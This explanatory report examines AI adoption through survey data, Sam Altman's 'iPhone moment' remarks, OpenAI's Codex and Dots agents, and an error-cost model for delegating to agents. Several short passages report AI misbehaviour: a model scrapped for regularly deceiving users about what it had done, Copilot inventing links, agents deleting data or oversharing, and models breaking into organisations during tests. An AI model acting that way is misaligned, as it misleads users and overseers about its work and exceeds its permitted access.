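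However, many customers switched quickly when they got a better offer. Blockbuster began selling a monthly pass in its shops nationally in May 2004 and had 2.1 million pass subscribers by the end of the year, nearly as many as the 2.6 million Netflix had gained in five years of selling subscriptions. These customers changed how they paid but stayed with the same company, which supports part of Altman's account. Later, Blockbuster let online customers return a disc to a shop and take home another film free. Commoncog's *How Blockbuster Nearly Killed Netflix* reports that Netflix had been winning about 70% of new online subscribers, but within two months Blockbuster was winning most of them. Blockbuster then replaced its chief executive, ended the free films and lost momentum.

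Video rental shops began losing their Friday-night customers when machines in supermarkets started renting DVDs for $1. The Los Angeles Times' *Redbox, Netflix growth make up for Blockbuster woes in 2009* (2010) reported that revenue from those machines rose 94% in 2009, while rentals at shops fell steeply and the whole market grew by 4%. A software company that keeps its customers because it still does one job better could lose them just as fast once a rival does that job too.

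## How far has AI use spread, and is habit what holds it back?

By late 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but that spring Americans used AI for only about one in every 16 hours they worked. Many people use it, but most use it for only a small part of what they do. Habit probably explains some of this, though firms and workers who don't use AI mostly say they see no use for it, don't know how to use it, or worry about their data.

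OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. The company had wanted a billion by the end of 2025. It was still just short in late July, as Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, so it missed its target by more than half a year. This is a more precise example of excessive ambition than the one Altman gave Senra. In the autumn, ChatGPT gained 200 million users in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

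### Why the surveys disagree

Survey estimates of AI use range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, depending on whom the surveys ask and what they count. The table's figure for adults comes from USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). Its three figures for workers come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a Gallup poll covered in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), and the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey described in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The Real-Time Population Survey asks about generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

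On AI use by firms, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the Census Bureau's business survey. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares that survey with a McKinsey survey and with payments data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, includes another executive survey.

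| Group | Survey | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Census household survey, June 2025 | Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% |
| Workers | Census household survey, March 2026 | Has used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks | 55% |
| Workers | Gallup, 23,717 employees, February 2026 | Any use at work over a year | 50% |
| Workers | Real-Time Population Survey, second quarter of 2026 | Used generative AI for work in the past week | 39% |
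| Firms | Census business survey, 21 September to 4 October 2026 | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Firms | Ramp, more than 85,000 businesses, September 2026 | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Firms | Yotzov and colleagues, nearly 6,000 executives, early 2026 | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Workforce | Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Works at a firm that uses AI | 78% |
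| Organisations | McKinsey, 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

The surveys of workers agree more closely than they seem to. In the Census survey, 55% of workers had used AI at work, and 70% of those had used it in the past week. That is 38.5% of all workers, almost exactly what the Real-Time Population Survey found. The Census survey also found that 24% of those users used AI every day, or about 13% of all workers, which matches Gallup's figure. So about half of American workers have used AI on the job, about four in ten use it in a given week, and about one in eight use it every day.

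AI use is harder to measure among firms, because most firms are tiny but most people work for large ones. If nine firms have five employees each and don't use AI, and a tenth has 255 employees and does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 85% of the workers are at a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they use AI the most. In October 2026, about 41% of them used it, compared with 21% to 24% of firms in each size group below 50 employees, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

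Firm size explains only part of the gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when the same responses are weighted by each firm's number of employees. The executives' survey gave 78% at about the same time. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think the survey asks only about substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI. The Census figure may also be inaccurate, because only about 10% of the businesses sampled responded.

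The Ramp figure needs the most care because FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents it as more than half of "all businesses", when it covers only businesses in Ramp's own transaction data. Those businesses may well be quicker than most to adopt new software. McKinsey's sample leans towards big organisations, since 36% of its respondents work at ones with revenue above $1 billion. The Census figure of 24.6% is the best available for the share of American firms that use AI at all.

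Comparisons over time are also difficult because the Census Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes, up from 3.7% in September 2023. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment*. A plumber who already used ChatGPT to write advertisements could now say yes. In October 2026 the wording changed again, because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering "do not know" has since reached 13.9%, up from 10% or 11% at the end of 2025, though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that nobody has established that the rise is linked to the new wording.

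Between those two changes in wording, use rose from 17.3% to 24.6% of firms in eleven months. That was faster than firms had expected, since their answers in the spring pointed to about 22% by the autumn. In the third quarter of 2023, they had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by TechInformed. Businesses therefore made a milder version of Altman's mistake in the same year he did, but their forecasts had become accurate by late 2025.

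### Faster than the internet

Generative AI has spread faster than the internet or the smartphone did. Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in their Real-Time Population Survey that about 39% of working-age Americans had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. About 20% of adults were using the internet at a similar point after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults had a smartphone in May 2011, almost four years after the first iPhone went on sale.

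ChatGPT had a big advantage over the early internet. It is free to try and runs on devices people already own, while someone who wanted to go online in 1997 needed a computer and a modem. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users. ChatGPT had an advantage there too, because far fewer people were online when Facebook reached that number in 2012. However, Facebook was counting monthly users, which is an easier standard than weekly users.

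People were not slow to start using AI, so Altman can't blame inertia for delaying them. If habit holds them back, it does so after they have tried AI.

### How much of the work does AI do?

According to the Real-Time Population Survey, American workers used AI for 6.3% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024. That averages about two and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives use AI regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

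The best recent evidence on delegation comes from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. One in five workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. This would include a chatbot drafting a report, so fewer than one in five have delegated work to agents. Among those who design software or computer systems, 57% use AI for that task, but only 10% let it do all or nearly all of the work. For record-keeping, the share who use AI is 25%.

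Firms also use AI narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms that use it do so in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it only to help employees with tasks, not to replace or create tasks. Most have added AI without reorganizing their work, like the factory owners who connected an electric motor to their old shafts and belts. In North Carolina, whose results closely track the national average, the NC Department of Commerce found that 63% of AI-using businesses had made no operational changes to support it, and only 16% had developed new workflows.

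### Effects on output

Workers' own estimates suggest that AI has added only a little to national productivity so far, though the effect could show up in official statistics if the trend continues, according to FRED Blog. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of working hours that AI saves rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in a little under two years. If workers turned all of that increase into output, it would add about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity, but they don't. Among workers at small businesses who finish tasks faster with AI, six in ten put the time into more or better work, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026).

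People can also be wrong about how much time AI saves them. In an early 2025 experiment with 16 experienced programmers, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to be wary of surveys. In Epoch AI's survey, workers reported that roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks now takes longer than before.

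Some jobs have clearly benefited from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so they could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained little. Customer support suits AI unusually well because customers bring the same problems repeatedly, in text, and past conversations show what worked.

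Across whole firms, the effects are much weaker. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or slightly less than half a percentage point a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms with broader AI use were doing better commercially, but successful firms can also afford more AI.

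### The reasons non-users give

If Altman's explanation is right, there should be many people and firms that know how to use AI and could benefit from it but carry on as before. Few non-users describe themselves that way. The Census Bureau asked businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months for their reasons. In North Carolina, 63% said AI was not applicable to their business. Smaller shares cited lack of knowledge (22%), concerns about privacy or security (22%), immature technology (13%), cost (7%) and a lack of skilled staff (6%).

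A roofer may answer "not applicable" after finding that AI can't fix a roof, but a bookkeeper may give the same answer without ever having looked at AI. Usefulness seems to matter a lot, since about a third of firms in professional services such as law and accounting were using AI at the end of 2025, compared with 18% of all firms. But nearly every law or accounting firm reads documents and writes letters, so some of the other two-thirds probably had a use for AI and hadn't found it. The reason could be habit, ignorance or a lack of time. These surveys can't rule out habit, because very few people would give it as their reason.

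Other surveys also put lack of usefulness and lack of knowledge near the top of the reasons businesses give for not using AI. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that businesses most often cited a lack of identified need and limited skills. ICIC, an American nonprofit that works on inner-city economies, reports that almost three-quarters of small-business owners who don't use AI cite a lack of knowledge of new digital tools. That is more than three times the Census figure for North Carolina, though the two surveys asked different questions of different firms. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) similarly found in Danish data that adoption depended mainly on a firm's size, digital infrastructure and educated staff, while the firm's productivity explained little.

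Some employees object to AI on principle. In a Gallup survey, nearly half of the workers who don't use AI cited ethical objections or concerns about data privacy and security, according to Semafor's *Why your employees aren’t using AI*. Others feared being replaced or felt unprepared. A more convenient product may not persuade someone who has decided on ethical grounds not to use AI.

Altman has some expert support. Kristina McElheran, who studies how firms adopt technology, told MIT Sloan that the biggest barriers may be inertia and adjustment costs, as they were with word processors and double-entry bookkeeping. She added that both exist for good reasons. But small firms are not generally resistant to new technology. In a 2025 survey by the small-business association NFIB, 57% of owners had introduced new or significantly improved technology within the past two years, though only 35% of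 those without employees had.

### Is AI simply not useful enough?

Jez Corden objects in Windows Central that most people don't find AI very useful. He says AI writing loses so much nuance and accuracy that he couldn't use it for work even if he wanted to. When he asked Microsoft's Copilot for links to some of his old articles, it made them up. He also argues that many companies that buy AI to raise productivity only raise their costs, because a firm that produces more still has the same limited number of customers.

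Corden is wrong if he means that most people who try AI get nothing from it. In the Census household survey, only 10% of those who had used it for work in the past week said it saved no time, and another 3% said they lost time by using it. Among American firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% use it for writing, which is the most common use. Most of that writing doesn't have to meet the standard of a published article. In Epoch AI's survey, workers used two-thirds of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, although only 6% needed no changes.

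Altman is closer to right about how much work AI is useful for. Six in ten workers don't use generative AI for work in a given week, and unreliable output limits what the rest can delegate to it. Someone who has to check every link in an AI-generated list saves little time. USAFacts reported that in June 2025, 35% of American adults said their household used AI to find information, but only 14% trusted what it found. People will use a tool they don't trust when mistakes do little harm, but not for tasks such as sending invoices, where mistakes matter more.

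Cost looks like a minor obstacle to starting to use AI, since few non-users mention it and ChatGPT has a free version. It probably matters more for heavy use of agents. Legal limits don't prevent all business use of AI. Health care is one of the most heavily regulated industries, yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI in early October 2026, slightly above the average for all businesses. But they may be using it for paperwork while the rules still keep it out of diagnosis.

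Security concerns are harder to dismiss as a reason for slow adoption, and Altman himself has described them. In February 2026, he said in TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026) that when OpenAI visits a company that wants to use AI, the company is not sure what to do or how to connect AI to its systems. The question OpenAI hears most often, he said, is "how do I think about security of my data". Firms feared that agents would read confidential information and share it with the wrong people. This is a much more practical account of slow adoption than the one he gave Senra six months later.

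He also cited the models' lack of context, which Bostrom compared to a permanent first day at work. A new employee learns the job from feedback, while the models "will soon do that, but right now they don't". Until they do, a busy person may reasonably decide that briefing them isn't worth the time.

In November 2025 about 54% of the workforce was at firms that used language models, and 41% of workers used generative AI for work. At least 13% of the workforce therefore worked at a firm with these tools and did not use them. The true share is higher if some users brought their own tools to firms that had none. Habit must keep some of these people from using the tools, but others have jobs with little use for them, such as driving a forklift. The surveys give no reason to treat habit as the main cause.

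### Capability overhang

In the same February interview, Altman gave another explanation, "capability overhang", meaning the gap between what existing AI can do and what people use it for. Because of this gap, he said, better tools would matter "more than intelligence for a little while". His example was the new Codex desktop app. He was surprised by how much people loved it, and he thought a little polish went a very long way when the model underneath could already do so much.

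Overhang and inertia both describe people who use less AI than they could. If the problem is overhang, customers are waiting for a product that makes AI's abilities easy to use, and OpenAI can build it. If the problem is inertia, customers may ignore that product even if OpenAI builds it.

Evidence for the overhang is suggestive. In Epoch AI's survey, workers reported saving time on 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, but on only 37% of those where it did part of it. This could mean that many people would save more time if they handed over more, but it is just as likely that they hand over the tasks AI does well and would save no time by handing over the others. Evidence from the Codex app is also inconclusive, because OpenAI released it in the same week as a stronger coding model, and users could have been responding to either.

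OpenAI's own researchers started using agents heavily only after the agents improved, which is a counterexample to the claim that habit holds back AI use. Much of what looked like unused capability at OpenAI in 2025 was probably work that the models could not yet do well enough.

### Have software companies lost their customers?

Lütke predicted that 2026 would be the year in which every business was up for grabs. The most direct evidence on software comes from the Census supplement of late 2025 and early 2026. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, reports that 16.1% of firms using AI nationally said it had replaced some of their existing software or equipment in the previous six months, and 10.1% had used it to replace tasks done by employees. Since about 18% of firms were using AI, roughly 3% of all firms had replaced software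 or equipment with it.

Altman was therefore right that most firms keep buying what they bought before. But 3% in six months is not negligible, and one in six firms that have adopted AI had already replaced something with it. Some may have switched to a newer product from the same supplier, and the question also covers equipment, so the number that dropped a software supplier is smaller.

Investors have reacted to AI faster than customers have. Altman told TBPN in February that there had been several big sell-offs of software stocks as new models came out, and that he expected more, along with big booms. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn for years to come, so they can fall long before any customer leaves. Investors can also be wrong about how soon AI will change things, as Altman was in 2023.

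Software was "definitely not dead", he said. He thought some companies now looked like a thin layer that AI could replace, but others held a good system of record, the database a business relies on for its orders, customers or accounts. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, is in the second group, and DoNews reported in December that its quarterly revenue was up 43% on the year before. We can't judge the industry by one fast-growing company, especially one we would expect to gain because AI needs the data it stores. But its growth does show that investors who sold every software share because of AI were too indiscriminate.

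### The small-business boom

Altman also told Senra that the greatest boom in small businesses was about to begin. Two weeks later he gave Axios some examples, which The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* examined. In one, somebody had used an earlier model to build software and sold it to 50 people for around $500 a month. If each pays that, the business brings in about $300,000 a year, a good living for one person but too little to have paid a team of engineers. Altman argues that AI has made products for such small markets worth building.

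Americans filed more than three million business applications in the first half of 2026, the most for those months since the Census Bureau's records began in 2005. That seems to support him, but roughly three-quarters of the rise since 2019 came before ChatGPT was released in 2022. The boom began during the pandemic, with applications rising from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021. At the pace of its first half, 2026 would end a little above six million.

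AI may account for part of the rest. Allen mentions research that found a jump in AI-related start-ups in 2023, but a company that sells AI is different from a bakery or games studio that exists because AI did its accounts or wrote its code. Still, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI in October 2026, a slightly higher share than among firms with five to 19.

Applications are also a poor measure of a boom, because filing one is cheap and most applicants never hire anybody. Altman's forecast depends on businesses surviving and earning money, and The Next Web found no evidence on either. First-year survival data for companies founded in June 2026 won't exist until June 2027.

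## What is an "iPhone moment", and has AI had one?

An "iPhone moment" is the arrival of a product that gets most people to use an existing technology in a new way. ChatGPT came close to being one for asking questions. AI hasn't had one for delegating work to agents, which is the kind Altman meant when he told Senra it was still to come. He blamed the products, and he was partly right, but agents would still make mistakes even if the products were better.

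### Altman's comparison

Senra asked what would make Altman use his own products more fully. In 新浪网's translation, Altman said he didn't know and that ingrained habits might only change gradually. He then said the present phase of AI products "reminds me of like smartphones before the iPhone", according to The AI Corner. He had used a Palm Treo, an early smartphone, in 2003 or 2004. He said it lacked multi-touch (a screen that responds to several fingers at once) and, above all, the product ideas that defined the iPhone.

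"Mostly a product failure" meant that people now have both an ordinary computer and an agent that can operate it for them, and don't know when to use which. The remark softens Altman's comment about inertia a few minutes earlier, because if a better product would change people's habits, those habits are not the whole reason for the delay.

It fits less well with how he spends his time. Asked how he would improve the products, he said he puts most of his effort into research and compute, and trusts everything else to follow if OpenAI makes models smart enough and supplies enough of them. But if the technological pieces already exist, smarter models are not what is missing. He added that capable colleagues run the product side, so he may only have been describing a division of labour.

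### The Treo and the iPhone

Altman is mostly right about the Treo. The Treo 600, which came out in autumn 2003, combined a phone with email, a calendar, a camera, a web browser and a colour touchscreen. Owners could install any of thousands of programs written for Palm's handheld computers. They typed on a tiny keyboard and used a stylus for small targets on the screen.

The first iPhone, which Apple began selling in June 2007, lacked some of the Treo's features. Owners couldn't install other companies' programs, copy and paste text, or record video. But they could control the whole phone with their fingers, and its browser showed ordinary web pages, which they enlarged by spreading two fingers apart. Apple opened the App Store a year later, with about 500 programs. The iPhone did very well despite having fewer features, which is good evidence for Altman's view that the product idea mattered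 most.

But the parts had also improved. The iPhone's screen had six times as many pixels as the Treo 600's, and its processor ran almost three times as fast. The cheapest iPhone had 4 gigabytes of storage, while the Treo had 32 megabytes of memory. Apple could hardly have built the iPhone in 2003 at a price many people would pay. Most of the parts a technology needs can exist before the last few are good enough.

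Mass adoption took much longer than the word "moment" suggests. Apple sold only about six million original iPhones. Four years after the launch, 35% of American adults had a smartphone of any kind, and Pew first found a majority, 56%, in 2013. BlackBerry, whose keyboard phones were popular for email and would later be replaced by the iPhone, still grew from about eight million subscribers in early 2007 to about 80 million in 2012.

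### A test for an iPhone moment

A 凤凰网 digest of the interview describes an iPhone moment as the turning point after which everybody feels they can't go back to the old way. Feelings are hard to measure, so a more practical test is whether most people who do a task now do it the new way by default. Smartphones met that test among American phone owners in about 2013.

A serious weakness of the test is that the iPhone would have failed it badly in 2008. An agent released in autumn 2026 could turn out to be AI's iPhone and still fail in December. An earlier sign is competitors abandoning their own designs. Google had been developing Android for phones with BlackBerry-style keyboards, and reworked it for touchscreens after seeing the iPhone.

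### Was ChatGPT the iPhone moment?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia told his company's developer conference in March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, that "we are at the iPhone moment of AI". He meant that AI had suddenly become so useful and easy to try that companies everywhere were rushing to build on it. Nvidia sold the chips they needed, so he had a commercial interest in saying this, but the rush was real, and by the end of that month Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had all released chatbots.

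Altman has a different standard. He is waiting for a product that completely changes "how someone interfaces with technology", and ChatGPT used a familiar interface, the text box. Two months after its launch, when people inside OpenAI doubted that its growth could last, Altman took five or six possible changes of direction to the investor Peter Thiel. According to the digest on 凤凰网, Thiel said that changing direction would be a mistake because Google had already proved that an empty text box works.

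9to5Mac's *AI awaiting its iPhone moment, says Altman* points out that many people in technology had owned pocket computers since the mid-1990s, long before the iPhone made them popular beyond enthusiasts. ChatGPT did something similar for language models, which researchers and programmers had been using for years. So Huang has a good case if an "iPhone moment" means the arrival of a product that brings a technology to the general public.

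For work, the evidence favours Altman, since most people who use AI still use it for only a small part of what they do.

ChatGPT may still pass the test. It turned four in November 2026, and when the iPhone was that age, in 2011, most American adults still had no smartphone. Nobody could be certain then that smartphones would replace ordinary phones, and most people with ordinary phones were still happily using them.

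### What Altman says is missing

He wants a way for people to know when to use an agent. He also wants the AI to have context, by which he means useful information about the person it is working for. He said he feels "more limited at this point" by the lack of this context than by the intelligence of the models.

Altman can't read every post on OpenAI's internal Slack, or every customer's story of where ChatGPT helped and where it failed. He would like an agent that has read them all and uses them to advise him on important decisions. He told Senra that plenty of people are clever, but none can read tens of thousands of pages and use them accurately a few seconds later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar point about everyday use to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that using ChatGPT before it had any memory was "almost like talking to a stranger".

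For example, an agent might accept an emailed invitation to lunch on Thursday because it can't see the text message in which its user promised that day to somebody else. To prevent that mistake, the user has to let the agent read the text messages. The context problem is therefore partly a question of permission, which rearranging the screen won't solve.

Brockman also gave the best evidence for a product failure. He said that Codex was hard to use for anyone who wasn't a software engineer, because setting it up produced errors that only a developer would recognise. He said OpenAI had done "the super hard part" by building a capable AI, and that removing these obstacles was much easier. Altman had made a similar point on Conversations with Tyler in October 2025. He told Cowen that OpenAI was "very far" from having his new kind of office software, but suspected this was because "we haven't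 made any effort to try", not because the models were far from good enough.

### Merging ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI has since made that effort. On 9 July 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses a person's files and connected apps to produce finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. A new desktop app combined it with ordinary ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser. Chris (2026), in *OpenAI bündelt Codex, ChatGPT Work und Browser in einer App*, found the app sluggish and warned that people new to Codex would have to adjust considerably.

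Altman told Senra that the separate products had been confusing, and that Codex had an unfortunate name because it was never only for code. He now wants OpenAI to offer a single interface through which a person or company uses AI for everything, and a single API that lets outside developers build products on OpenAI's models. He said OpenAI shouldn't try to make every kind of product itself or compete with all its customers.

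The merger did not immediately make it clear which tool to use. 虎嗅网's *GPT-5.6发布后Codex活跃用户日增百万，OpenAI与Anthropic展开算力促销战* (2026) reported that users had to choose between Codex and ChatGPT Work, which overlapped, and that some felt OpenAI had created a new division. A later OpenAI update kept Codex as a separate view with its own history.

Use still grew very quickly. Codex had five million weekly users in early July, more than five times as many as in January, according to 新浪网's *Codex、ChatGPT为何合体* (2026). Codex and Work together had nine million by mid-July and ten million by July 21, when Hall's *OpenAI launches small business program* (2026) reported the figure. These counts may not be comparable, because OpenAI did not explain how it defined an active user of the combined products. The merger also doesn't account for all of the growth, because OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-5.6,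 at the same time and suspended subscribers' five-hour usage limit. Ten million was only about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users that month.

### Dots, Muse and a device

Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September, are closer to what Altman described. A dot is an agent that is always running, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement. People can message it in ChatGPT, by text or in workplace chat programs. It also looks for things to do without waiting for a request, so its owner no longer has to know when to use it. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

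Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried several such assistants and was most impressed by Dots. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), his dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and helped fill in an insurance form by finding his lease and looking things up on city websites. This was a short test by someone who reviews technology for a living, but the tasks were ordinary office chores, including the kind of email Altman still answers by hand.

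OpenAI first offered Dots only on its more expensive plans, then opened them to $20-a-month subscribers and to users in Europe on 2 December. The delay was due mainly to computing power and had little to do with the interface. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, had said that Dots needed too much computing power and that a wider release would require a breakthrough in efficiency (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI says it has now made that breakthrough, and that its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. Texting a dot is still only for Pro subscribers (송, 2026, *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*).

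Meta released its own always-on agent, Muse, on 8 September. Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of the purchases the agent makes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is fast for six weeks, but setting up an account is a much weaker sign of adoption than giving the agent work every day. Anthropic released an early version of a similar agent, Claude Duet, also on 21 October. Neither Muse nor Claude Duet had reached European consumers by early December, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026).

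Three large companies thus released similar products within about six weeks. Competitors are converging on a design, as phone makers did after 2007, but it's too early to know whether customers will adopt it.

OpenAI is also working on hardware. In 2025 it agreed to pay about $6.5 billion for a company co-founded by Jony Ive, who led the design of the iPhone. In early 2026 it told a court that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. A device that could see or hear what its owner was doing would provide some of the context Altman wants, but using it would require a lot more trust than typing into a text box.

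### Would a better interface be enough?

The iPhone comparison leaves out a problem that Apple did not have to solve. An agent makes decisions for its owner, and some of them are hard to undo. A phone only opens what its owner touches, so a wrong touch usually wastes a second or two.

Whether to leave an agent unsupervised depends on how much time it saves and how much a mistake costs. If it saves $s$ minutes on a task, makes a serious mistake with probability $p$, and each mistake costs $L$ minutes to put right, leaving it alone pays only when

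$$p<\frac{s}{L}$$

The table applies this to four chores with invented but plausible figures.

| Chore | Time saved | Cost of a mistake | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a mailing list | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 50% |
| Booking a restaurant | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 8% |
| Replying to an investor | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 1% |
| Paying a supplier | 5 minutes | 40 hours | 0.2% |

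An agent that is right 95% of the time is good enough for the first two chores but nowhere near good enough for the others. For the investor and the supplier, its owner should check the work before it goes out. The agent still saves the owner four minutes if checking a reply takes one, but it wastes time if checking takes six. A good interface can make checking much faster. Newton's insurance form, for example, would be far quicker to check in an interface that showed the relevant lines of the lease than in one that showed only the completed form.

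But this only works if the agent honestly reports what it did. The day before launching Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra. A clear, convincing display would have made the scrapped model more dangerous, because people would have had less reason to check its work.

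In an OpenAI evaluation that covered mistakes such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a demanding test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for Sol, and needed about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Most of what people ask of a dot is easier than that test, but a model with that score could still fail often.

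OpenAI's rules for dots suggest that it doesn't see the interface as the only obstacle. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, dots ask before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software, and users can add their own rules. Before a dot can buy something through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November, the user has to review the seller, the items and the total, then approve the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Dots are still some way from the "personal AGI" described in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, which would know its owner's taste and book a concert ticket without asking.

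These restrictions have since loosened. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT agent required users to watch while it sent an email and blocked bank transfers by default. By late 2026, a dot could handle an email or a purchase with much less supervision. This probably required better models, and design improvements such as Wallet's single approval screen made it convenient.

Giving an agent more context makes the trust problem worse, because an agent that has read all of someone's messages can leak all of them. Users can't delete a dot's memories one at a time, 송 reports, so removing one embarrassing fact may mean losing useful ones. Gizmodo argued in August that habit was far from the only barrier. It pointed to AI's poor reputation and to the models that had broken into other organisations during tests, and a simpler app addresses neither concern.

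Altman's diagnosis therefore holds best for small, reversible chores, and for people who gave up on Codex because they couldn't set it up. For payments, contracts and anything sent in the owner's name, reducing errors matters more than a new interface. Shopping should be an early sign of how much people will delegate to AI, because purchases are frequent, fairly small and often refundable. AI accounted for less than 1% of payments on Black Friday, according to 송, but Wallet had begun its gradual release only two weeks earlier.

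## Did warnings of extinction and job loss turn the public against AI?

Warnings may have added to the public's distrust of AI, but the polls don't suggest they were the main cause. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped in 2023 and has hardly moved since. The figures Altman complained about, a 25% chance that AI would destroy the world and the loss of half of all jobs, most likely come from remarks Dario Amodei of Anthropic made in 2025, and Altman exaggerated both.

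Altman told Senra that "a lot of the people building AI" had been giving the 25% figure but racing ahead "because otherwise those bad guys will do it first". He said others had claimed that half of jobs would go "in the next year" and that they hoped everyone would be okay. Windows Central quoted him as saying that all this "seems really scary". He was also unimpressed by promises of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody), because the field had said little about why people should have more power and freedom.

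Altman named nobody, but many listeners thought he meant Anthropic, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). OpenAI had already criticised Anthropic in similar terms. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's positive message would win, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports.

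### Amodei's two figures

The 25% comes from an Axios event in Washington on 17 September 2025. The interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

Amodei's answer was broader than the question. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to cover serious misuse and threats to social systems as well as existential risks. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed ten million people, things would have gone very badly, but humanity would survive. His probability of extinction could therefore be well below 25%. The quoted answer also gives no timeframe.

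People outside Anthropic have given similar estimates. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

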